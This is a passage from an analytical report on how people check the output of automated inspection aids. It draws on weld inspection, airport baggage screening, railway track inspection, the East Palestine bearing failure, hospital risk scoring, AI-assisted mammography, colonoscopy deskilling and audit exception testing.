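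The experts nevertheless rated eddy-current testing as less risky than the other methods because they believed its software was reliable. This led Bertović to test what people do when the software is wrong.

### Seventy trainees and a faulty list

Bertović recruited 70 trainees from two organisations that teach materials testing. They knew enough about the field to understand the task, but none had evaluated recorded data before. After half an hour of training, they received seven images of welds containing a total of 36 defects. Each image came with a list of defects and a copy of the image with those defects marked, both presented as the software's output. But Bertović had prepared the lists and put seven errors in them. Three defects were missing, two had the wrong size, and two entries described defects that did not exist. The entries for the other 31 defects were correct.

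The trainees had to check whether the lists included every defect and gave the correct size for each. Bertović excluded two trainees who had changed almost every size and had apparently misunderstood the task. The table shows how many errors the other 68 accepted.

| Error in the lists | Number | Accepted on average |
|---|---|---|
| Missing defect | 3 | 1.75 (58%) |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 (49%) |
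| Entry for a defect that did not exist | 2 | 1.07 (54%) |

Every participant accepted at least one error. They overlooked defects missing from the list 58% of the time and wrong entries 51% of the time, even though they knew exactly where to look for the wrong entries. The small difference suggests that the lack of a prompt was not the only difficulty. Seven errors are too few to confirm this, and they may not have been equally hard to spot, but many trainees evidently did not check the listed entries thoroughly either.

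Some trainees may also have seen an unlisted defect and dismissed it. The training had taught participants to ignore harmless bright patches in the images, which came from the screws used to move the canister lid and from the starting point of the evaluation. They could easily have mistaken an unlisted defect for one of these patches.

Bertović obtained usable screen recordings from 44 participants. All of them opened every image, but only 57% zoomed in on all 36 defects, and 39% measured them all. The 17 who accepted two or three of the omissions zoomed in and measured less often than the 27 who accepted one or none. This is partly because the count of zooms included the three missing defects, and someone who never noticed a defect had no reason to zoom in on it. That problem does not apply to the wrong entries, and participants who accepted more of those also zoomed in less.

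Half of the trainees had read beforehand that the software's results were "almost always correct", and the other half had read that they were "not always correct". Afterwards, both groups rated its performance about equally. Bertović concluded that the message had not changed what people thought of the software, and so did not compare how many errors each group accepted. The experiment therefore does not show whether a good reputation makes people check less. One sentence of reassurance was also a weak test, because the lists contained an error within the first two images and the training had covered what to do when the software was wrong.

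Participants who caught their first error among the first seven defects accepted an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, while those who caught their first one later accepted 4.1. This fits the life-support experiment of Manzey and colleagues, in which an early failure made people check more carefully. But careful people would catch an error sooner and accept fewer of the rest anyway, so the comparison is only suggestive.

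### Mistakes added to correct entries

The trainees also introduced errors into correct entries. About 71% of them gave the wrong size for at least one defect whose listed size was correct, and 15% rejected at least one real defect. The table compares the lists before and after checking.

| | Lists as supplied | After checking (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 36 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 4.8 |
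| Entries for defects that did not exist | 2 | 1.5 |

The check found about one missed defect and introduced nearly three sizing errors. That is a poor trade-off if size determines whether a component is fit for use, though missing a defect is normally worse than measuring it badly.

Bertović calls these changes disuse, but suspects that the trainees misapplied the measuring rule rather than distrusted the software. Another experiment in the same dissertation supports this, because participants who evaluated ultrasonic images with no list from the software to check still got five or six sizes wrong on average.

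The ultrasonic participants overlooked only about one defect in 37, compared with two in 36 for the trainees with the faulty lists. This only hints at what the missing comparison with unaided work would show, because the images and the testing method were different.

People can also be uncritical of a list that another person has written. In a further experiment, Bertović gave 55 people, mostly trainees, a list of defects in the same ultrasonic images to check, and attributed the list to a colleague. It omitted three defects, gave eight wrong sizes and included two false entries. The checkers reduced the omissions and false entries, but ended up with about as many wrong sizes as the original list. Telling some of them that the colleague had years of experience made no difference to how they rated the colleague's work. Bertović had expected checkers to make less effort when they believed the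 colleague was experienced, but found no sign of this.

Working inspectors may expect little from a second inspection. Bertović cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors said they were unlikely to find anything a previous inspector had missed. An inspector who believes this has little reason to search beyond a list of findings, whether a person or a machine produced it.

The experiment with the software's lists is seriously limited by the lack of a comparison group working without them. Bertović left one out, assuming from the research on mammograms that people over-rely on such aids. As a result, nobody knows how many of the three missing defects the trainees would have found unaided, or whether the lists reduced that number. The experiment does establish that a person's check of a finished list is a much weaker safeguard than people might assume from a signature.

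The participants' inexperience and the material also limit the results. The seven images contained unusually many defects, which the manufacturer had produced to help develop the testing methods. Bertović also doubts that one real evaluation would contain all three kinds of error, because a badly adjusted program tends to repeat the same kind of mistake. An inspector of ordinary welds would see many short or empty lists. A defect missing from the list might stand out more in an otherwise clean image, or the inspector might have stopped expecting to see one.

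### Lists of damage in aircraft maintenance

Aircraft mechanics also use eddy-current testing, for example to look for cracks around fastener holes. They inspect the inside of an engine with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube. If software lists the damaged blades in the recording, the person checking the list has the same two jobs as Bertović's trainees, confirming the entries and looking for any damage the software missed.

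A blade that the camera never showed clearly will be missing from both the list and the recording, so comparing the two will not reveal it. Enkvist and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in manual scanning, where the operator relies on memory to cover the whole area and can miss a critical flaw by skipping part of it. An inspector who did not make the recording is less able to notice such a gap.

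Aviation rules require a person to make the final decision. In the European Union, authorised staff must certify that an aircraft is fit to return to service after maintenance, and American rules require the person approving the work to sign the maintenance record.

Bertović's percentages do not apply to engine inspection, because the trainees examined one type of weld for one general kind of flaw. An engine can have nicks, dents, burns and cracks, and a mechanic may leave some damage in place if it is within the manufacturer's limits. Listing the wrong size for a flaw could therefore matter as much as omitting the flaw, because a blade outside the limits could appear to be within them, or the reverse.

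### Aids for screening cabin baggage

An airport screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides whether to clear it or send it for further search. Many airports allow 15 seconds for this. Older screening aids look for explosives by their material and draw a frame around anything suspicious. Newer ones recognise guns, knives and other objects by their shape.

CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, surveyed ten companies that sold the newer type of system for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). Those that disclosed figures reported detecting more than 80%, and often more than 90%, of almost every category of item, with guns slightly easier to detect than knives. They reported false alarm rates of between almost zero and 10%. Each company had used its own test items, so the figures are only a rough guide. Several said that their systems did worse when objects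 lay at an awkward angle or overlapped heavily, and crowded bags are difficult for people too.

The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) called giving this search to machines a reasonable first step because human visual search was "uniformly unreliable". Software already checks hold baggage first, and people then inspect the bags on which it has raised an alarm, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026). Smiths Detection, a manufacturer, advertises its checkpoint system in *APIDS* as preparing the way for "alarm-only viewing". In the experiments on cabin baggage, screeners still looked at every image, which makes it possible to measure how they deal with threats that the aid has not marked.

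### Bombs that the aid did not mark

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98. Each judged 384 images, of which 48 contained a bomb, a gun or a knife built into an electrical device such as a laptop or a kettle. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no aid. A second group also saw them in trays but had an aid for detecting explosives. A third had the same aid but saw the devices inside packed bags. The aid framed 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms. The researchers told the screeners how often it was right and let them practise with it.

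| | Devices in trays, with the aid | Devices in bags, with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners missed | 42% | 54% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses in the second row to over-reliance on the aid, but their figures do not establish this. The screeners also cleared about half of the bombs that the aid had framed in red, so these bombs must have been very hard to recognise. The group without an aid found fewer bombs in trays than the group with one, but the published text does not give a separate unaided rate for the four bombs that the aid missed. There was no unaided group for bombs in bags.

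The aid framed 75% of the bombs in the trays. Screeners using it found 58% of the framed bombs and 40% of the rest, or about 54% overall. The unaided group found fewer, so it missed more than 46%. Screeners with the aid missed 60% of the unframed bombs, which is higher than 46%, but the aid may have missed the hardest bombs. Some over-reliance is likely, given the evidence from other fields, but it could account for much less than the full 60%.

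Overall, the aid improved the detection of bombs in trays, but screeners also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. For bags, the same calculation gives a joint detection rate of about 39%. The study had no unaided group for bags, so it is unknown how many of those bombs screeners would have found alone. The aid may therefore have helped with bags too, although Huegli and colleagues conclude that it helps only when the task is easy.

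In both settings, the aid alone would have done better than the screener and the aid together, because it framed 75% of the bombs and screeners then cleared many of them. The researchers therefore recommend further searching every bag that sets off an alarm, while screeners keep looking for threats in the others. If screeners kept finding unframed bombs at the same rate, this would raise detection to about 85% in trays and 80% in bags. It would also mean searching the 9% of harmless items on which the aid raised a false alarm.

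Dismissing alarms was understandable, however, because only 12 of the aid's 46 alarms, about one in four, were correct. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found a similar result in an earlier experiment with 122 screeners, reported in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. When only about 30% of alarms were correct, screeners ignored roughly half of the true alarms on difficult targets. They also found that a good aid brought large benefits where unaided performance was low and small ones where it was already high.

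In the 2022 experiment, the screeners' stated trust in the aid did not correlate significantly with how often they followed its alarms or how often they cleared images without alarms. The explosives aid also did not make them worse at finding guns and knives, so they apparently did not take the absence of a frame to mean that an item was safe in every respect.

### Frames in the wrong place

Screeners handled the tool's misses much better in a second experiment. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed the results of 99 screeners who each judged 534 bags, including 64 with a bomb, 32 with a gun and 32 with a knife. The aid again framed three-quarters of the bombs and missed the other 16. This time the bombs were not built into devices that hid their wires and detonators.

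Screeners found between 90% and 93% of all bombs, depending on the group. Even if every bomb they missed was among the 16 that the tool did not frame, they must have found at least about 60% of those, compared with 40% in trays and 18% in bags in the earlier experiment. Screeners can evidently catch many of the tool's misses when they have learned to recognise the target. The conditions also favoured them, since 12% of the images contained a bomb, almost three times the share in 2022, and 60% of the alarms were correct.

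The researchers mainly wanted to know what happens when the frame is in the wrong place. The aid made 32 mistaken alarms in every group. For one group they were all on harmless bags, for another they were all on bags with a gun or knife somewhere outside the frame, and for the third they were evenly divided between the two. The groups that saw misplaced frames detected knives less often, by about eight percentage points. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise.

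Screeners may have checked the frame, found nothing explosive in it and ended their search, as people did when a box appeared on the wrong chocolate bar. But if misplaced frames directly caused the misses, the group with twice as many of them should have missed more knives, and it did not. Huegli and colleagues suggest that this group may have learned that a mistaken alarm always meant there was something else in the bag, a rule that did not hold for the group with mixed errors. That is plausible, but no airport would give screeners such a clue.

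Neither experiment recorded where the screeners looked. In *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), the research centre CASRA said it had used eye tracking to compare how screeners look at threats with and without the newer aids for guns and knives. It said it would publish the findings after analysing them.

Knowing more about an aid may not be enough to recognise its mistakes. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about an AI system. Those given detailed information scored higher on a test of facts but were no better at explaining the system's correct and incorrect suggestions on actual images. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

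### Welds, engines and bags compared

The table sets out the conditions under which people in the three main experiments dealt with tool misses.

| | Weld lists | Bombs in devices (2022) | Bombs, guns and knives (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Map of eddy-current signals | Colour X-ray from two angles | Colour X-ray from two angles |
| Output of the aid | List with positions and sizes | Frame on the image | Frame on the image |
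| How common targets were | 36 in 7 images | 48 in 384 images | 128 in 534 images |
| Time allowed | No fixed limit per image | 15 seconds per image | 15 seconds per image |
| Tool misses that people also missed | 58% | 60% in trays, 82% in bags | About 40% at most |
| Unaided group | None | Trays only | None |

None of the percentages measures how many extra misses the aid caused. For that, the comparisons in mammography remain much better evidence.

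Targets are rarer in real work than in any of the three experiments. Threats in cabin baggage are so rare that airports raise the rate screeners see to between 2% and 4%, mostly by projecting stored images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real bags. That is still well below the 12.5% and 24% in the experiments, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm when targets are rarer. How often an engine inspector sees damage depends on the engine and on what counts as damage, so no single rate describes that work.

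Inspectors also differ in how much time they have to check a machine's findings. In the 2025 experiment, screeners typically needed three to four seconds to report a bomb, and a screener at an airport has other bags waiting. A weld inspector can reopen the recorded data the next day. An engine inspector may also have a recording, but the aircraft may be due to leave. Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether the contrary evidence was accessible without unreasonable effort, and by that standard the screener has the best excuse for relying on the aid.

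Responsibility also differs between the jobs. The screener clears a bag with a click and may never think about it again. The weld inspector signs a report that covers the whole weld, including parts with no entry on the list, and the engineer who releases an aircraft may be signing for inspections that other people carried out. Bertović's trainees let through about the same share of what their tool missed as the screeners who had 15 seconds for each tray, even though a signature and unlimited time should encourage a fuller search. The match may be a coincidence, because the defects were not equally difficult, the trainees were beginners, and Bertović had told them that speed counted. It is still a reason to doubt that more time alone would lead people to look beyond the list.

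## When unflagged items get less inspection or none

Bertović's trainees and the baggage screeners could see every image, but an organisation can decide in advance that unflagged items will get fewer inspections, fewer inspectors or no inspection. A missing flag then leads to acceptance by rule, whatever any inspector thinks of the aid.

Such a rule can look very effective on paper. Suppose the workshop sends its inspector only the parts that the aid flags. The inspector examines 585 of the 10,000 parts and finds 85.5 of the 100 cracks, compared with 79.8 if they examined every part unaided. If the inspector also examined the unflagged parts, the workshop would miss three fewer cracks, but skipping those parts avoids 94% of the examinations.

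If the aid's sensitivity falls below about 84% and the cracks haven't changed, a workshop following the rule finds fewer of them than it would unaided. Nobody there would notice the decline, because nobody examines the parts with the missed cracks. Almost all the parts with misdrilled holes would also leave the building unexamined.

### What track-measuring trains can detect

Railways are now making this kind of decision about track. Automated track inspection measures the shape of the track with lasers, cameras and other sensors on a moving locomotive or rail car. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the American rail safety regulator, counts defects in gage (the distance between the rails), profile (how level each rail is along its length), alignment (how straight each rail is), crosslevel (the height difference between the two rails) and warp (how sharply that difference changes).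 It also counts curves whose shape is unsafe at the permitted speed.

The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which supports wider use of automated track inspection, says the technology found more than 10 times as many defects as visual inspection in some pilot programmes. But a missing bolt may not change the shape of the track, so a system that measures only shape can miss it. Railroads want to free inspectors to concentrate on switches, rail joints and "diamonds", where two tracks cross, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. The unions also stress the value of experienced inspectors at switches.

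The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that, according to the track workers' union, automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects and only a person can detect the other 74%. This doesn't contradict the claim of 10 times as many defects, because a machine could find far more geometry defects than a person does and still find no loose bolts. The union may understate what automation can detect, though, since the regulator also mentions camera systems and tools for grading the wooden ties under the rails.

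### The American dispute over visual inspections

American rules written in 1971 require two visual inspections a week on most busy railroad lines. Railroads may run as many measuring trains as they like, but they need a waiver from the regulator to inspect less often in person. From 2018, the regulator let the largest railroads test combinations of more measurement and fewer visual inspections. In January 2021 it gave one of them, BNSF, a waiver covering more routes.

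The regulator then rejected a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and ended the remaining tests. It also refused to let BNSF extend its waiver, and in 2023 a federal appeals court found that it had not adequately explained that refusal. An advisory group met 11 times without reaching agreement, and the regulator closed the group's task in March 2024. According to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*, the regulator also proposed a rule that would have required railroads to ensure that automated inspection did not eliminate jobs.

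In April 2025 the railroads' trade association asked for a waiver covering its members. The regulator granted part of the request that December and opened the waiver to all railroads for five years.

| | Railroads' request | Waiver granted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Measurement of track geometry | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
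| Time to deal with a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to normal visual inspections if there are too many defects | After two months | The next inspection week |

Less frequent inspections give a defect more time to grow. If inspections are evenly spaced and the inspector always finds the defect, a defect that only a person can see will go undetected for an average of 1.75 days with two inspections a week, 3.5 days with one, and about a week with two a month. If the inspector finds it only half the time, the averages are three times as long. The monthly geometry run also does not have to cover crossovers, the short tracks that connect parallel lines, so a crossover could lose a weekly visual inspection and get no geometry measurement in its place.

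The railroads say safety improved in tests by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even when visual inspections fell from twice a week to twice a month, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. Their main evidence was a fall in geometry defects. More frequent measurement could cause that fall by itself, because crews would repair the track sooner, so it is poor evidence that the dropped inspections were unnecessary. Several railroads in the tests never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections. In 2023, the regulator concluded that automated measurement had shown "potential safety benefits" but said it needed more data.

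The waiver's safeguard has the same weakness. A railroad must return to the normal number of visual inspections if it exceeds 2 geometry defects, or 0.1 serious ones, per 100 miles measured. Deteriorating switches with many loose bolts would not trigger this. The Federal Railroad Administration also requires monthly reports of the defects that inspectors find, and notice of any derailment within 24 hours. But the number of defects found visually may fall simply because inspectors visit half as often. Derailments are a better measure of harm, but they are reported only after the harm has occurred.

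Railroads are at different stages of using the waiver. In June 2026, the World Socialist Web Site reported that CSX planned to reduce human track inspections, and accused the industry of using the technology to cut jobs (*US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026). Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August, according to the union. At the end of October, the company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated inspection only as a supplement. The line had four derailments in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect, but these are not evidence of the effect of fewer inspections because the company had not cut any there.

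The union wants railroads to measure track more often and keep all the visual inspections. That is safer because the machine and the inspector find different defects, but the railroads would give up most of the savings. The regulator will review the first year's results before deciding whether to allow further cuts. To learn much from them, it will need to compare similar lines with the same measurements but different numbers of visual inspections.

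### The overheated bearing at East Palestine

An organisation can also let through a problem that its equipment has flagged, if the flag's level doesn't require anyone to act. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, because a wheel bearing had overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, and a fire and a chemical leak forced about 2,100 residents from their homes for five days.

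Railroads place infrared detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of passing bearings. A healthy bearing is typically 20°F to 25°F warmer than the surrounding air. In its accident report, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) gives these readings for the bearing that failed:

| Time | Detector | Degrees above air temperature | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | None |
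| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical, to an analyst |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical, to the analyst and the crew |

Norfolk Southern's system sent a critical alert when a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature. At Salem the bearing was far below that, but it had warmed by 65°F in 26 minutes, so the system reported a temperature spike. This alert went only to an analyst, who was monitoring the railroad's whole network alone. The analyst was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains and didn't notice the spike alert.

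Noticing the alert might not have helped much. Under the procedures, the analyst was to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but there was no deadline and the train did not have to stop. An inspection was mandatory only after a different alert, for bearings that had run hot past several detectors. This bearing had given only one abnormal reading, and the next detector was 19 miles away.

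The crew therefore heard nothing from the detectors until about a minute before the derailment. A security camera at Salem had filmed flames and sparks coming from the bearing, and another at New Waterford had filmed it glowing, but the railroad had no access to either camera. Investigators found that the detectors had worked as designed, and concluded that the crew might have found the failing bearing if the alert at Salem had required them to stop and inspect the train.

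The crew did not show automation bias, since they had no other evidence to ignore. The railroad had already decided how much evidence would justify stopping a train, and a rapidly warming bearing didn't meet that standard. With a lower threshold, crews would stop more trains for sound bearings, and the analyst would have to divide their attention among more alerts. A second analyst would have made it more likely that somebody saw the Salem alert, but someone would still have had to decide whether to stop the train.

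The six largest railroads later agreed to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature and to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune (2024) points out that neither change seems likely to have prevented this derailment. The reading at Salem was well below the new threshold, and a line can average 15 miles between detectors and still have a 19-mile gap. A detector 15 miles past Salem would have been near New Waterford, where the bearing was visibly glowing. Even a detector there might not have been enough, because heat from a burning bearing can take time to reach the surface that the detector measures.

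### Choosing which hospitals to inspect

In 2013, England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and other care providers, introduced a scoring system called Intelligent Monitoring to help decide where to send its limited number of inspectors. The system rated each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) on about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The system added up the scores, expressed the total as a percentage of the worst possible total and sorted the trusts into six bands.

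The commission had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016, whatever its score. Researchers could therefore compare the scores with what inspectors found, including at trusts the system had rated safe. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison for 103 inspections at 90 trusts.

The scores were almost useless for finding poor care. Inspectors rated 39 of the 50 trusts in the three higher-risk bands as "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate" (78%), and 43 of the 53 in the three lower-risk bands (81%). The system's sensitivity was therefore about 48%, no better than tossing a coin. A low-risk score gave no reassurance, since poor performers were slightly more common among those trusts than among all the trusts inspected.

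It was somewhat better at identifying the worst trusts. Six of the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band were rated "Inadequate", compared with seven of the other 76, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the commission had visited only the highest band, it would have missed seven of the 13 inadequate trusts and would not have found out.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Inspectors' ratings can be wrong too, and conditions at a trust could change between its score and its inspection, typically two and a half months later. The commission may have used other information to decide which trusts to visit first, which could have made the scores look better or worse than they were. A single score for a whole trust may hide one bad department. Griffiths and colleagues note that an earlier scoring system had shown some promise, so their results do not rule out a better one.

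When poor care is this common, targeting inspections could achieve little anyway. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that it may be better to inspect every trust in turn, even at longer intervals, or to choose trusts at random. Either approach would also keep producing the inspection results a regulator needs to check a scoring system, which it would lose if it stopped visiting trusts with good scores.

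The commission later replaced Intelligent Monitoring and examined which indicators were most closely related to its ratings, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*. The government's 10-year health plan now calls for an AI warning system that would quickly send inspection teams to places where it detects problems. Pulse's *CQC will use AI to prompt inspection* raised the old system's history with Bola Owolabi, the commission's chief inspector for primary care, who replied that the new system was not meant to catch people out. That may reassure doctors who worry about being flagged, but patients of unflagged doctors have more reason to ask how often the system will miss poor care.

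### The Swedish trial of fewer readers

The best evidence for inspecting unflagged items less comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial in which an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The system also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

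The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table takes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, interval cancer rates from HealthDay (2026), and sensitivity and specificity from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

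| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists using AI found a larger share of cancers with no more false alarms and less reading. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, though the researchers set out to show only that it was not meaningfully higher, which they did. They also reported, in a summary republished by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group had unfavourable characteristics.

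The rise in sensitivity overstates how many missed cancers the system prevented. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, even if interval cancers had not fallen. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would have been a harm of the system.

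Several features made the trial reasonably safe. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a low score removed only the second reader. Sweden also invites women back every 18 months to two years, or every year if they are at higher risk, which limits how long a missed cancer can go before the next screening. Finally, the trial assigned women to AI screening at random, so the researchers could compare similar groups.

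They could also learn about the system's misses without relying on it. Some missed cancers cause symptoms between screenings, and doctors then diagnose them regardless of the AI's score. The trial included more than 100,000 women and had about 175 of these interval cancers to compare. A railroad that cuts visual inspections has no similarly common outcome to check, and waiting for hidden defects in turbine discs to cause failures would be reckless.

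The trial tested the one-reader rule and the help with detection together. The help may have improved readers' performance enough to hide some harm from removing a reader, so the overall result does not isolate the rule's effect. The result is also no evidence for leaving low-scoring mammograms unread. Still, the trial is much stronger evidence about a complete screening service than the small experiments in which researchers chose cancers that the software had missed. An organisation can evidently give unflagged items less human attention and get better results overall.

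### Loss of skill among people who search less

People who search less may also become worse at searching. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the AI.

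The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

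The AI was switched off during these examinations, so the doctors could not have been relying on the absence of a mark. They may have lost some skill, or got used to searching less closely. A change of habit seems more likely, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, but the study did not record how the doctors searched.

The AI may not have caused the fall in the detection rate. Patients examined after the AI was introduced were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests workload as another explanation. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The study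 cannot rule this out because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in the two periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. The doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards. Both were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful drop in detection.

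In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skill rather than lost it. When AI helps detect growths, a doctor might spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the system switched off. This is a sensible precaution, but they go too far in saying the study showed this reallocation, because the study did not measure what the doctors did with any attention they saved.

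Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, are more worried. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less over the bowel wall when they used AI, and suggest that trainees may never learn to search systematically. The Polish study team replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, which proper trials should test.

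Budzyń and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In their reply, they warn that such trials may exaggerate the benefit if using AI on other days had already made the doctors worse at working without it. If those doctors' detection rate had fallen as much as the Polish doctors' did, only about two points of the gain would be an improvement on their performance before AI. That assumption is pessimistic, since doctors in some trials may have used AI little beforehand.

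Loss of skill would be especially a problem where unaided people are the backup. Under the American track waiver, a railroad that has too many geometry defects must return to its normal schedule of visual inspections the following week, which doubles the number of inspections on most busy lines. It can do that properly only if it still employs enough inspectors who can recognize a failing switch.

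## Exceptions and the untested remainder in audits

Auditors of company accounts have always left most records unexamined. A large company may make a million ledger entries a year, and an auditor working by hand can compare only a small selection of them with invoices, contracts and bank statements. Software can apply a test to every entry. The auditor then investigates the few that fail, known as exceptions.

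An audit firm can then truthfully say that it tested 100% of the entries. This may mean only that software applied a few rules to each one, though it sounds like a full inspection. The entries that passed are like the workshop's unflagged parts.

### From a ledger to a list of exceptions

A ledger entry records an amount, a date, the accounts it affects and usually the person who made it. Simple audit software checks these details against rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets international auditing standards, gives an example in its *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). An auditor runs 50 common routines on a garden centre's ledger to flag entries such as those made at weekends or for amounts ending in 999. Weekend sales are normal for the garden centre, but it closes in December and January, so a sale recorded in those months would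 be suspicious. The auditor has to write an extra routine to find such sales, because the standard 50 could miss a fictitious January sale for an ordinary amount.

Other software compares one set of records with another. In *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, mentions matching invoiced quantities with shipped quantities. In its *Thematic Review* (2025), Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes machine-learning tools that search all of a company's journal entries or sales for unusual patterns. With these tools, someone still has to decide how unusual an entry must be to count as an exception.

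The first run often produces too many results, and the auditor narrows the settings. Suppose it flags 9,000 entries and the auditor cuts this to 400. The other 8,600 now look as clean as the rest of the ledger, even though the first settings flagged them. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) accepts such changes when the auditor has learned something about the business that explains the results. It rules out narrowing the settings to save work, to match last year's number of exceptions or to make up for poor data. Someone who reviews only the final 400 cannot tell why the auditor narrowed the settings.

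### A million entries and 400 exceptions

Suppose that the auditor investigates all 400 exceptions and finds that 100 are wrong, each overstating profit by an average of £2,000. The company corrects them. How many of the other 999,600 entries are wrong depends on the software's sensitivity:

| Share of wrong entries that the software flags | Wrong entries found | Wrong entries left | Overstatement left |
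|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 11 | £22,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | £200,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | £1.8 million |

The auditor sees the same 400 exceptions and the same 100 errors in all three cases. Suppose also that an error of £1 million would be material, meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. The corrected accounts would then be acceptable in the first two cases and materially wrong in the third. The auditor could not tell from the list of exceptions whether the accounts were acceptable.

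Even in the third case, more than 99.9% of the unflagged entries are correct. Any one unflagged entry is therefore very likely to be correct, but the accounts as a whole may still be wrong. Auditors give an opinion on the whole, so small errors matter if there are enough of them. For this reason, the IAASB requires auditors who test an entire population to keep using performance materiality, a threshold set below overall materiality to allow for undetected errors.

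The workshop could estimate its software's sensitivity by cutting parts open, but an auditor can seldom establish the truth about every entry in a ledger. Fraud, unlike a crack, can also be adapted to avoid detection. A manager committing fraud may learn which amounts and dates the software flags and avoid them, so last year's sensitivity may be a poor guide to this year's.

Some errors cannot appear on the list. A bill that the company never recorded is not among the million entries, so no test of those entries will find it. Someone may also have removed odd-looking data while preparing the file for analysis. If the company supplies both sets of records for a matching test, an employee can alter both to make them agree. When a company gives auditors electronic documents that it received from outside sources, such as purchase orders, the PCAOB now requires the auditors to find out where the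 documents came from. They must also test whether the company changed the documents, or test its controls over them.

### What a random sample adds

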